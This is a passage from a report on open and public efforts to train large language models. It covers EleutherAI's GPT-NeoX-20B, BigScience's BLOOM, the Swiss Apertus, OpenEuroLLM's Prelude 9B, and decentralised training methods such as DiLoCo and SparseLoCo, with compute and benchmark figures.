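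Training the full GPT-3 took about 21 times as much compute as training GPT-J, so a run on the same chips at GPT-J's speed would have lasted about 103 weeks. The team had made a similar estimate before GPT-J existed. In early 2021, it told VentureBeat that even with Google's loan it could not produce a GPT-3-sized model in under two years.

### The bargain with CoreWeave

The day after the Pile came out, EleutherAI announced that it had found the GPUs for its original goal, training a model on the scale of GPT-3. CoreWeave, then a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computers for graphics and machine learning, had approached the group and offered to provide them. No money would change hands, but in return EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", publish the weights for anyone to use, and distil the model into a smaller, cheaper one.

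EleutherAI had already planned to publish and distil the model, so it gave up almost nothing in the deal. Microsoft held an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and CoreWeave wanted an open alternative that its customers could run on rented chips. Biderman told members that the company was keen on "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

Under this arrangement EleutherAI chose the design, the data and the licence, and CoreWeave controlled the number of chips and when they arrived. The team had told VentureBeat that it hoped to release its model as soon as August 2021. By July its software could handle 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide shortage of GPUs was delaying the hardware. EleutherAI had little choice but to wait, whereas a paying customer might have demanded a delivery date or gone to another supplier.

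CoreWeave also got to offer the finished model a week before the public could download the weights. On 2 February 2022 it began selling access to GPT-NeoX-20B through GooseAI, a joint venture with the company behind the writing service NovelAI. EleutherAI (2022) described the delay, which had not been among the terms announced a year earlier, as a thank-you to its donors.

In return for months of computing, CoreWeave got only a week's head start in offering the model as a service. It could not extend that lead because EleutherAI then published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, so any competitor could offer the same service. CoreWeave's hardware gave it a more lasting advantage. Running the model took two top-end gaming cards or one professional card, and adapting it took much more hardware. *GPT-NeoX-20B* acknowledges that wide access to such models depends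 on wide access to computers, which CoreWeave rents out.

EleutherAI seems never to have delivered the distilled model. EleutherAI's *Training LLMs*, an overview of the models it has released, does not mention one.

### The model that EleutherAI never trained

GPT-NeoX-20B has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. Black, Biderman and colleagues report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they trained it on twelve servers with eight A100s each, for 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens. That makes 472 billion tokens, although EleutherAI later wrote in a retrospective that it stopped the run after 400 billion. By the compute rule, the run took between 4.8 × 10²² and 5.7 × 10²² FLOPs, depending on the token count.

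The run lasted 1,830 hours, or eleven weeks. At the same speed, the same 96 chips would have needed fourteen to sixteen months to train a model of GPT-3's size, assuming no failures. NVIDIA estimated that 1,024 A100s could train such a model in 34 days. The volunteers could write the software for a GPT-3-sized run, but they never had enough chips at once to finish one in a reasonable time.

The team also lacked the compute for trial runs at full size. It chose its training settings by experimenting with smaller models and interpolating between the values OpenAI had published for two sizes of GPT-3, and warned that these settings were probably not the best. Even so, scaling experiments, tests and evaluation took the equivalent of another 920 hours on the same machines, half as long as the training run. In total, the project used about 264,000 GPU-hours, roughly a quarter of the million BigScience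 had available when planning its model.

Free use of chips did not cover the team's cash expenses. OpenAI charged for each use of GPT-3, so the team could not afford to test GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt, the setting in which GPT-NeoX-20B did best. The team was also unable to test GPT-NeoX-20B's programming ability, which many of its design choices were meant to improve, because it had underestimated the cost.

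In its second retrospective, EleutherAI called GPT-NeoX-20B the "largest and most performant" open model of its type at release. The claim about size is sound. Twelve other models of the conventional, dense design were larger, but the public could use only GPT-3, and only through OpenAI's paid service. Whether GPT-NeoX-20B performed best depends on the tests. Against Meta's 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model, it did better on 22 of 32 tests, worse on four and about the same on six. But in a table published with EleutherAI's release announcement, FairSeq averaged 50.4% across seven language tests and GPT-NeoX-20B 49.3%. The full GPT-3 averaged 54.0%. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 29.0%, FairSeq 26.8% and GPT-3 33.4%.

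Three months later, in May 2022, Meta announced OPT-175B, its own copy of GPT-3, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Meta, which had its own data centres, had reached the goal that EleutherAI set itself in 2020.

### From collective to institute

By then the group was also losing people. Leahy and Black left to found Conjecture, an AI safety company, so EleutherAI lost the lead developer of its largest model. Two more groups of members started their own organisations, one for training models on human preferences and one for medical AI. Other core members took jobs elsewhere. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI said the main obstacle to its work was that doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour working week was "unsustainable for most contributors".

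Yet members had written 28 papers and released ten software packages in the previous eighteen months. They had also helped retrain AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and developed new ways to generate images from text. Volunteers could evidently finish many small projects, but a very large model was harder because it needed the same few experts for a year or more, and they spent much of that time waiting for hardware. In a group where everyone picks their own work, nobody can order people to stay on such a project.

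Meanwhile, the arrangement spread to other fields. LAION, another group organised on Discord, used it to build two huge image datasets, though Phang and colleagues note that the group did much of its research on a second, private server.

In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute led by Biderman and two other long-standing members, and more than twenty regular contributors began doing research full-time. Its funders included CoreWeave and another cloud company, Lambda, as well as Stability AI, Hugging Face, Canva and the investor Nat Friedman, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. The institute could now pay salaries but still relied on companies, some of which profit when people use open models.

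EleutherAI also stopped competing on model size, explaining that others now released large models. This was more than an excuse for missing its target, because even in its first retrospective, when it still expected to train a GPT-3-sized model, the group wrote that building one was "never our final ambition". But the explanation leaves out the shortage of chips, and in its current account of its history EleutherAI mentions the aim of replicating GPT-3 but not that it never did so. The release record suggests that EleutherAI could not keep up with the largest models and also had less reason to try once others were publishing them.

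EleutherAI's later work, such as the Pythia suite, needed far less compute at one time. The Evaluation Harness, which runs the same tests on different models, began as a tool for checking EleutherAI's own releases and became, by the institute's account, the standard way to measure open models. In June 2025 the institute published the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text that avoids the problem with Books3.

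In November 2026 EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff, apparently fewer than in 2023, though the earlier count may have included researchers employed elsewhere. About a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators work with them. The institute divides its work into open-source AI, science and safety. Its research topics include training data, languages other than English, how a model's internal structure develops during training, what tests really measure, and safeguards for open-weights models.

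Most of this still takes place on the public Discord server, where there is little distinction between employees and volunteers. In August 2025 members started a summer programme in which newcomers work on research projects with a mentor. According to EleutherAI, the idea came from a conversation in the server's off-topic channel, and the organisers ran the first edition at short notice and without a budget. They ran the programme again in 2026.

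## Public supercomputers: BigScience, Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

In 2021, while EleutherAI was waiting for CoreWeave's chips, researchers in France were planning an open model of GPT-3's size on an existing national supercomputer, Jean Zay. It had close to 2,700 GPUs, and its owner, the public agency GENCI, gives researchers time on it for free. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) traces the project to talks between GENCI, the computing centre IDRIS, which runs Jean Zay, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The project, also called BigScience, lasted a year and a half and produced one large model, BLOOM.

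### How a computing grant works

Public supercomputers serve many sciences, so most projects share them through a queue. A team first writes a proposal explaining what it wants to compute and how many processor-hours it needs. If the reviewers approve, the team receives an allocation of processor-hours to use by a certain date. Its programs then wait in the queue and run for a limited time, often a day or less, before making way for others. The team pays nothing, but it cannot exchange spare hours for money to pay salaries, and it usually loses any hours left at the deadline.

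Training a large language model is hard to fit into a shared job queue because it needs hundreds of chips at once for months. A team can save a checkpoint and rejoin the queue, but every wait lengthens the run. BigScience instead had exclusive use of 52 servers, each with eight A100 GPUs, for 18 weeks, according to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*. The team kept four servers in reserve for breakdowns, which left 384 GPUs for training, or about 1.16 million GPU-hours.

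The text, the design and the software all had to be ready when those weeks began. Akiki and colleagues write that the work on the data should have started with rules for handling it, followed by a search for sources, then preparation and analysis. There was no time to do these steps in order, so the participants did as much as they could in parallel, with mixed success.

### How BigScience made its decisions

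More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and at least 365 of them contributed directly to something it released. Stella Biderman and other EleutherAI members took part. The participants formed working groups, ten at first and eventually thirty, on subjects such as data sources, model design, engineering, testing and law. They made most decisions by consensus. Before going ahead, a group had to address the concerns of anyone affected by the decision or with relevant expertise.

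The participants chose the languages in stages. They started with eight of the most widely spoken, then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they promised to select the sources and guide the processing. This rule kept out languages that nobody in the project could check, but it made the list depend on who took part. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists 46 natural languages, including Basque and Catalan but not German, Russian or Japanese, although German came second to English in a survey that 24 participants answered.

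Many of the languages on the list have very little text in the training collection. English makes up 30% of the 1.61 terabytes, and simplified Chinese 16%. The 22 languages from sub-Saharan Africa, nearly half the list, together make up less than 0.03%. Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, about as much as a short book.

The participants took more care over their sources than most developers did at the time. They identified 252 sources, many at events with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Fluent speakers set the filters for each language, and the project asked some owners, such as the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission. These sources did not contain enough text for such a large model, so 38% of the collection came from OSCAR, an existing set of web pages. BigScience wanted to set up an international organisation to govern such data, but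 could not before training began. It could publish only 223 of the collection's 498 parts because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the owners, and it invited researchers to apply for access to the whole. BLOOM is less open than EleutherAI's models in this respect because BigScience was more careful about other people's rights.

The team chose the model's size to fit the grant. It assumed 100 trillion useful operations a second from each chip, not counting those that the software repeats to save memory. That came to 4.2 × 10²³ FLOPs in total over the whole window, and the team planned to use 3.9 × 10²³ to allow for downtime. A trend line fitted to its smaller models suggested training a model with 392 billion parameters on only 165 billion tokens. The team worried that rare languages would then get too little text, so it decided on 300 to 400 billion tokens instead. With the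 planned compute, this allowed 160 to 200 billion parameters. The team compared the speed of 20 designs and chose one with 176 billion parameters.

While BLOOM was in training, researchers at DeepMind published a better method for dividing compute between model size and training text. By that method, the best use of BigScience's budget was a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. BigScience had collected only 341 billion tokens, so it could hardly have followed this advice even if it had come earlier. It did extend the run by 25 billion tokens of repeated text. A smaller model would also have been much easier for other people to run, which mattered for a project meant to widen access.

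The team had only one window, so it had good reason to be cautious. In trials with a 104-billion-parameter model on older chips, training had broken down beyond recovery. The team kept an extra step near the model's input that made training more stable, even though it lowered a small model's average test score from 43.5 to 42.2. A number format that the team could avoid on the A100s had probably caused the breakdowns, so the step may have been unnecessary. The team could have found out by training BLOOM without it, but a failure might have used up the grant.

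The licence was also a compromise. It lets anyone use BLOOM for free but forbids 13 kinds of use that the participants considered harmful. BigScience based these restrictions on its ethical charter and its description of what the model could and could not do.

### BLOOM's training and results

BigScience trained BLOOM for about three and a half months, from March to early July 2022, on four times as many chips as EleutherAI had used for GPT-NeoX-20B. One or two GPUs failed each week, but spare servers took over automatically and the software saved a checkpoint every three hours. The worst interruptions lasted five to ten hours. The run used 1.08 million GPU-hours and covered 366 billion tokens. By the compute rule, it used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, almost exactly the planned amount and 23% more than GPT-3 used.

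The figure doesn't include the preparation. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run caused only about 37% of the carbon emissions from BigScience's computing on Jean Zay, so the trials and tests must also have needed a great deal of machine time.

On HELM, a large set of English tests from Stanford University, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had described two years earlier, but less accurate than newer models, including Meta's OPT. On a smaller set of English tests, with one worked example in the prompt, BLOOM equalled or beat OPT. But all the models scored close to chance on several of these tests, so the HELM result deserves more weight.

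BLOOM did less well on programming for its size. It solved 15.5% of the problems in a standard test on the first attempt, compared with 15.4% for GPT-NeoX-20B, which took about a seventh of the compute to train. Given 100 attempts at each problem, BLOOM solved 55% and GPT-NeoX-20B solved 41%.

Training on many languages weakened BLOOM's English. In the team's trials, a small multilingual model averaged 38.6% on English tests, while an English-only model of the same size averaged 41.7%. But BLOOM could translate well between languages with plenty of text. From English to French it scored 45.0 on a hundred-point scale, compared with 42.0 for a small model that Meta had built for translation. From Swahili to Yoruba it scored 1.3, so the translations were useless. Meta's model did no better on that pair, but the result shows that including a language in training helps little without enough text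 in that language.

After pretraining, BigScience trained BLOOM further on tasks in 46 languages. The resulting model, BLOOMZ, was much better at following instructions. It scored considerably higher on several multilingual tests where BLOOM had done little better than chance.

### Why the collaboration ended with the model

BigScience held its last workshop on 27 May 2022, before BLOOM had finished training. Some groups carried on, but nobody trained a successor to BLOOM. Participants also started new projects, including BigCode, which works on models for programming, and a speech and text consortium funded by the European Commission.

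The main reason seems to be that BigScience was never a legal entity. According to Akiki and colleagues, the participants considered creating one but decided that it would take too long. Staying informal let company employees join without formal approval from their managers, but it also meant that BigScience could not raise money, hire staff or pay for anything besides computing. Most participants were unpaid and fitted the work around their jobs. The grant covered a single period, and when it ended there was no employer or budget to keep the team together while somebody applied for another grant.

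Hugging Face, a private company, supplied much of the management for BigScience, which trained its model on a public agency's supercomputer. Two Hugging Face employees managed the project, one full-time, and the company often stepped in when consensus was too slow for a deadline. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved as much without this help.

In the survey at the end, almost 70% of respondents said they would join a follow-up project, and most suggestions were for more steering, more funding and a chance to join earlier. Only 24 people answered, probably the more committed ones, but their complaints match the organisers' account. The organisers advise future projects to put substantial resources into management from the start.

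### Apertus: two universities and their supercomputing centre

The Swiss model Apertus comes from institutions that will outlast any single grant: the country's two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) lists a core team of 17, all from the two universities, and three leads. Researchers from other Swiss institutions helped, but the group was far smaller than BigScience.

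The team released Apertus on 2 September 2025 (Allen, 2025, *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*). It has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and its training text covers more than a thousand languages. The team trained both versions on about 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs at a time for the larger one. By the compute rule, the larger model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, sixteen times as many as BLOOM and two and a half times as many as Marin's 535B model. Public supercomputers can evidently support very large runs when the centre that owns them is a partner in the project.

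Apertus is a fully open model, and its developers tried to respect the wishes of people who did not want their text in it. A website can publish a file called robots.txt listing which pages automated programs may collect. Many sites began to exclude AI companies only after 2022, when public archives already held copies of their pages. If a site barred AI crawlers by early 2025, the Apertus team also left out its pages from older archives. The team filtered out personal information, and it skipped a small share of tokens when adjusting the weights so that the model would not learn long passages word for word.

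This is more than the law clearly required when the archives collected those pages. But robots.txt records the website operator's wishes, so an author can't use it to exclude an article on someone else's site. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, the project's earlier home page, describes Apertus as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements". Two of the project's advisers came from the law firm Vischer, which is unusual for a research team.

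In the team's own tests of general language ability, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus base model did about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was then over a year old. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* calls Apertus competitive with top open models "at an equivalent scale", but the strongest open models are now much larger. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) found that a year after its launch, Apertus had passed four million downloads but was still weak at some important tasks. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person or program can download a model many times.

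Unlike BigScience, the Swiss team continued its work. In June 2026 it released Apertus Mini, 16 small models that demonstrate ways of making a model cheaper to run. Apertus 1.5 followed in July. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*, the new version can work with images and sound and is better at reasoning and using other software. The cloud company Phoeniqs, which sells access to Apertus 1.5 from data centres in Zurich and Basel, regards it as the first Apertus version on which AI agents can be built. The team plans more versions over the coming years.

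In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to Lumo, its AI assistant. Anchisi (2026) reports in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use. Companies with popular chatbots get such feedback every day and can use it in post-training. The Apertus team had to wait a year for it because universities and supercomputing centres do not normally run services for the public.

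The case for a national model is clearest for Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article named after the umbrella organisation for Romansh, reports that Apertus had become clearly better at translating into the language. The organisation credits its own translation system with part of the improvement. Large companies have little commercial reason to arrange such a partnership. In the Italian-speaking region of Ticino, an in-house translation service runs on an adapted version of Apertus.

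### OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is a much broader alliance. It started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million came from the European Union's Digital Europe Programme. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* names twelve research partners, including Charles University in Prague and the universities of Oslo and Helsinki, as well as companies such as Aleph Alpha, LightOn and AMD Silo AI. The partners have promised a series of strong models for all official EU languages and some others, along with the data, code and tests. The budget does not cover a supercomputer, so they rely on separate allocations on machines in several countries.

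On 3 December 2026 the consortium released its first official model, Prelude 9B. OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, reports that the consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna. The model has 9.1 billion parameters, so training took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, 1.4 times as much as BLOOM but a twelfth as much as the larger Apertus model. The release includes intermediate checkpoints, code, training logs and most of the data under the Apache 2.0 licence, although the text for the last phase of training is still to come. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) considers this openness a real advantage for companies that must check where a model's data came from, and notes that the release includes the data summary required by the EU's AI Act.

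Prelude is a base model, so nobody can use it as a chatbot yet. OpenEuroLLM describes it as experimental and has promised a post-trained version within weeks. In the consortium's own comparison, Prelude was among the strongest open models on multilingual tasks and roughly matched other fully open models of its size in English.

About 80% of Prelude's training text is English, mathematics or computer code, and the other languages share the remaining 20%. By comparison, English made up only 30% of BLOOM's text. A model for European languages can still benefit from this mix, because far more good text exists in English and the model can apply some of what it learns there to other languages. The consortium saved work by following the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and using datasets from NVIDIA and Ai2, among others. Prelude does not depend on Alibaba, since the architecture is public and the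 consortium trained the weights itself, but this project for European independence relies heavily on what American and Chinese developers chose to publish.

EuroLLM, a smaller European project with a similar name, released three models before OpenEuroLLM released its first, Prelude. After a model with 1.7 billion parameters, EuroLLM released one with 9 billion on 9 December 2024, almost exactly two years before Prelude. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) describes it as the most capable open European model of its size at the time. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) introduced a model with 22 billion parameters in February 2026. All three cover the 24 official EU languages, of which BLOOM covered only four (English, French, Spanish and Portuguese). The two projects did not do quite the same work, since Prelude covers 35 languages and its developers used the intervening time to publish much more of their training process.

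### Are public consortia slow?

The dates give a mixed answer.

| Model | Counted from | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B, for comparison | EleutherAI's founding, July 2020 | February 2022 | 19 |
| BLOOM | Start of BigScience, January 2021 | July 2022 | 18 |
| Apertus | Start of the Swiss AI Initiative, December 2023 | September 2025 | 21 |
| Prelude 9B | Start of OpenEuroLLM, February 2025 | December 2026 | 22 |
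| Apertus 1.5 | Release of Apertus | July 2026 | 10 |
| EuroLLM-22B | Release of EuroLLM-9B | February 2026 (report) | 14 |

The public consortia took 18 to 22 months to produce a first large model, about as long as EleutherAI, although BLOOM and Apertus were much bigger than GPT-NeoX-20B. The starting dates are not strictly comparable, because the Swiss AI Initiative also does other research. But BigScience was not slow for its time, since even Meta announced OPT-175B only two months before BLOOM came out.

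Training accounts for little of this time. BLOOM trained for about three and a half of its 18 months. Prelude trained for about two of its 22 months, if Leonardo's GPUs, a version of the A100, ran as fast as BigScience's. The rest of the time went on forming a team, agreeing on goals, collecting text, running trials and waiting for a place on a machine. A team has to do some of this only once, which helps to explain why Apertus 1.5 took half as long as Apertus.

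All of these projects are slow compared with the companies, however. Alibaba released Qwen 3 in spring 2025, when OpenEuroLLM was a few months old. Prelude uses nearly the same architecture, which was more than a year and a half old by the time Prelude came out. Alibaba had also trained its own 8-billion-parameter version on more than three times as much text. A base model released this late is still useful for research and for checking where data came from, but few people will choose it for its abilities.

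The number of partners is a plausible cause of delay. OpenEuroLLM has the most institutions and took the longest to release a first model, while the small Swiss team has the shortest interval between versions. With so few cases, differences in money, machines or ambition could also explain this. BigScience had the most participants and still finished in 18 months. Its fixed window may have helped, because nobody could delay the start of training to continue a discussion. EleutherAI had no such deadline and waited for chips that arrived late and in smaller numbers than it had hoped.

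A fixed window of computing time does more harm after the first model. A company that learns something from one run can apply it in the next as soon as its chips are free. A consortium may have to write another proposal and wait for reviewers who are also considering proposals in climate modelling and chemistry, and its staff may leave in the meantime. A team can't recover the hours if its run fails, and the window can force it to settle its design before the relevant research is finished, as happened with BLOOM's size.

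In exchange, the consortia do some things that companies have less reason to do. BigScience let speakers of a language decide whether and how to include it, the Apertus team honoured opt-outs even for old copies of web pages, and OpenEuroLLM has published logs and data that a company would normally keep private. A further argument, from legitimacy, is that people should have a say in a technology that affects them and that their taxes help to pay for. The consortia meet this standard only partly. BigScience's participants came from 38 countries, but they were unelected volunteers, and more of them came from the United States than from any other country, although France supplied the computer.

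Of these projects, Apertus has come closest to solving the problem of securing the next grant, because the centre that owns the computer helps to build the model. OpenEuroLLM's partners also include supercomputing centres, such as those in Barcelona and Jülich, but their machines are hundreds of kilometres apart. OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude on Leonardo alone.

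## Training one model over ordinary internet links

The usual way of training a large model is designed for chips that are all in one place, so a consortium such as OpenEuroLLM cannot simply join its partners' supercomputers. Groups that want to train one model on scattered computers have to change the training method.

The usual method is data parallelism. Several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and work on different text. After every batch of text, each group calculates a *gradient*, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction and size of the change that would have improved the predictions. The groups exchange their gradients and all apply the average, so the copies stay identical. No group can start its next batch until the exchange is complete.

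The Covenant-72B model has 72.7 billion parameters, so its gradient takes up about 291 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. A participant needed about 40 seconds to compute one step, but sending that gradient at 110 megabits a second, the upload speed that Lidin and colleagues assume, would have taken nearly six hours. Links between servers inside a data centre carry tens of gigabytes a second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, so the same transfer takes seconds there.

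Breakdowns are another problem, because one missing machine stops the exchange for all the others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace the faulty part and restart from a checkpoint, but on a network of strangers' computers, where somebody may leave every few minutes, a run that restarted each time would make little progress.

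### Early experiments

In 2020, the year EleutherAI's members decided against pooling their graphics cards, Max Ryabinin and Anton Gusev published a proposal for crowdsourced training. It used a mixture-of-experts model, whose parts are separate enough for different volunteers to hold. Ryabinin and others, working as Learning@home, also released Hivemind, free software for training models over the internet. In 2021, Ryabinin, Thomas Wolf (who helped start BigScience) and others wrote a paper on "open collaborations".

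These experiments influenced the larger runs that followed. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) cites both the 2020 proposal and Hivemind, and Ryabinin is one of its authors. He also led the work on SWARM, a 2023 method for splitting a model between unreliable computers. Agora builds on this method.

### DiLoCo: exchanging less often

A simple remedy is to let each participant train alone for a while and exchange results only occasionally. Researchers had used this idea for years to train small models on phones and other devices. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models at Google DeepMind. One round works as follows:

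1. Every participant starts with the same shared parameters, θ, and its own portion of the text.
2. Participant *r* trains its copy for H steps without contacting anyone, and ends with slightly different parameters, θᵣ.
3. It subtracts the new parameters from the old ones. The result is its *pseudo-gradient*:

   Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

4. The participants exchange their pseudo-gradients and calculate the average, Δ.
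5. They all update the shared parameters in the same way and begin the next round:

   new θ = θ − α × Δ

The number α sets the size of the update. If α is 1, the new shared parameters are the average of all the participants' parameters. DiLoCo adds *momentum*, which carries part of the previous rounds' movement into the next update, so the parameters move further in directions that recur from round to round.

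Increasing the number of local steps, H, reduces communication, but the copies drift further apart and their average becomes a poorer summary of what each has learned. Douillard and colleagues tried values from 50 to 2,000 on a model with 150 million parameters and settled on 500. The model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, was only 2.9% higher at 1,000 steps than at 50.

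With eight participants, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better). Conventional training on the same amount of text in the same time reached 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication. Conventional training with eight times as many sequential steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. DiLoCo also worked when participants had very different kinds of text. However, the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, and most runs started from a model that had already received 24,000 steps of conventional training.

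### SparseLoCo: sending smaller updates

A DiLoCo participant communicates rarely, but each pseudo-gradient it sends contains one number for every weight in the model. Even at 8 bits per number, a pseudo-gradient for Covenant-72B would take up 73 gigabytes and need about an hour and a half to upload. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced SparseLoCo, the method that Covenant-72B uses. SparseLoCo shrinks the message in two ways and keeps a record of whatever it leaves out.

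*Top-k selection* keeps only the values furthest from zero. *Quantisation* rounds each remaining value to one of a few levels. With 2 bits per value there are four levels, and a small table lists what each stands for. *Error feedback* stores the difference between the full update and the compressed message, and adds that difference to the participant's next update.

In the formulas, eᵣ is the stored remainder, β is a number slightly below 1, and Q stands for quantisation:

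- Add the remainder to the new pseudo-gradient: aᵣ = β × eᵣ + Δᵣ
- Select and round the values to send: sᵣ = Q(Top-k(aᵣ))
- Store what was left out: new eᵣ = aᵣ − sᵣ
- Update the shared parameters: new θ = θ − α × (average of all sᵣ)

Suppose one weight should change by 0.1 in every round, but other weights always need larger changes. Top-k selection alone would never send the 0.1. With error feedback and β at 0.95, the stored value grows to 0.195 in the second round and about 0.8 by the tenth, and is eventually large enough to send. Lidin and colleagues' statement that this avoids losing information is nearly true, but each remainder fades by 5% a round, so a small change that occurs only once may disappear before it is sent.

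Adding only top-k selection to DiLoCo gave poor results. SparseLoCo also drops DiLoCo's shared momentum, because the stored remainder already carries past movement forward. Sarfi and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each participant its own momentum and deleting the largest quarter of that momentum's entries after every round, much as SparseLoCo removes the values it has sent. The final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for standard DiLoCo and 2.868 for DiLoCo without momentum.

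They also compared complete methods on a model with 512 million parameters, using eight participants and 10 billion tokens:

| Method | Final loss (lower is better) | Size of each message | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 |
| DiLoCo, 15 local steps | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of values | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of values | 2.79 | 5 MB | 163 |

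At the 3.12% setting, SparseLoCo almost equalled conventional training while sending about 900 times less data over the whole run. This is the best controlled evidence for the method, because all the models had the same design and were trained on the same text. Covenant-72B sent 1.56% of its values, between the two SparseLoCo settings, and exchanged them half as often. It is also about 140 times as large as the test models, so we cannot use the table to work out exactly how much the method reduced performance at that scale.

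### The bandwidth calculation for Covenant-72B

The software divides the model's weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest values from each. Every value takes 2 bits, but the recipient also needs to know which weight it belongs to. There are 4,096 possible positions in a block, and 4,096 is 2¹², so the position takes 12 bits:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits per block

Sending all the values at 32 bits each would take:

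4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits per block

The message is therefore about 146 times smaller, at about 2 gigabytes instead of 291. Participants send it once every 30 steps, so on average they send almost 4,400 times less data per step than if they sent full 32-bit gradients at every step.

Most of the message now consists of positions. Each position takes 12 bits because the weights are divided into blocks. Without blocks, it would take 37 bits to identify one of the 72.7 billion weights. A more efficient encoding could in theory reduce the 12 bits to about 7.4, but Lidin and colleagues found that it took too long to run.

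Each round reportedly consisted of 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds for everything else, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the reported connection speeds of at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, a participant needs about 145 seconds to upload a 2-gigabyte update and another ten minutes to download updates from up to 19 others, which total 38 gigabytes. The chips would then be computing for less than two-thirds of the time. The participants may have had faster connections, or the limits may apply to each of a participant's eight chips. Either way, the 94.5% figure probably does not apply to a server with a single connection at the reported speeds.

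### Three runs with complete copies

Three large runs gave every participant a complete copy of the model, and a fourth split the model between participants:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | What they exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Whitelisted; up to 14 servers with eight H100s each | All values at 8 bits, every 100 steps |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Whitelisted | Heavily compressed updates, every step |
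| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Permissionless; up to 20 per round with at least eight B200s each | 1.56% of values at 2 bits, every 30 steps |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Permissionless; about 60 outside machines at a time | Compressed results between layers; 5% of weights every 20 steps |

The company Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1, which used DiLoCo. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) notes the claim that it was the first model with 10 billion parameters trained on decentralised hardware. A server that failed or joined late could fetch the latest checkpoint directly from another participant. Each round took about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of communication, so the chips were computing about 82% of the time. In its next project, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect used scattered machines for reinforcement learning.

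Consilience, a model from Nous Research's Psyche network, used DeMo, which strongly compresses updates and exchanges them at every step instead of taking local steps between exchanges. In Sarfi and colleagues' small-scale test, DeMo's final loss was 2.83 or more, higher than DiLoCo's.

In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative pretraining run on globally distributed hardware so far, by both model size and compute. On average, 16.9 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed at some point. The run took about 6,200 rounds of 21 minutes each, or about three months.

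The organisers had to monitor and adjust the run throughout. When participation was low, they extended the schedule by holding the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, constant for 13,500 steps. Later, when progress stalled, they reduced α from 1 to 0.65. The network of strangers did only the pretraining, and the organisers fine-tuned the model separately afterwards.

Each participant uploaded its update to storage at the cloud company Cloudflare, and the others downloaded it from there. This makes the run dependent on a large company, but direct connections are difficult even between institutions that trust one another. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) first planned to spread a model's layers over several university clusters. The universities' firewalls made direct links unreliable, so the team switched to a central server that every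 site connects to. A consortium of universities would probably face the same obstacle. The team's experiments are still small, with models of up to about a billion parameters.

### How good are the resulting models?

Lidin and colleagues compared the three models with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open research project LLM360, and Meta's Llama 2 70B, both trained in ordinary data centres. The scores are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly without worked examples in the prompt.

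| Test | Guessing | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
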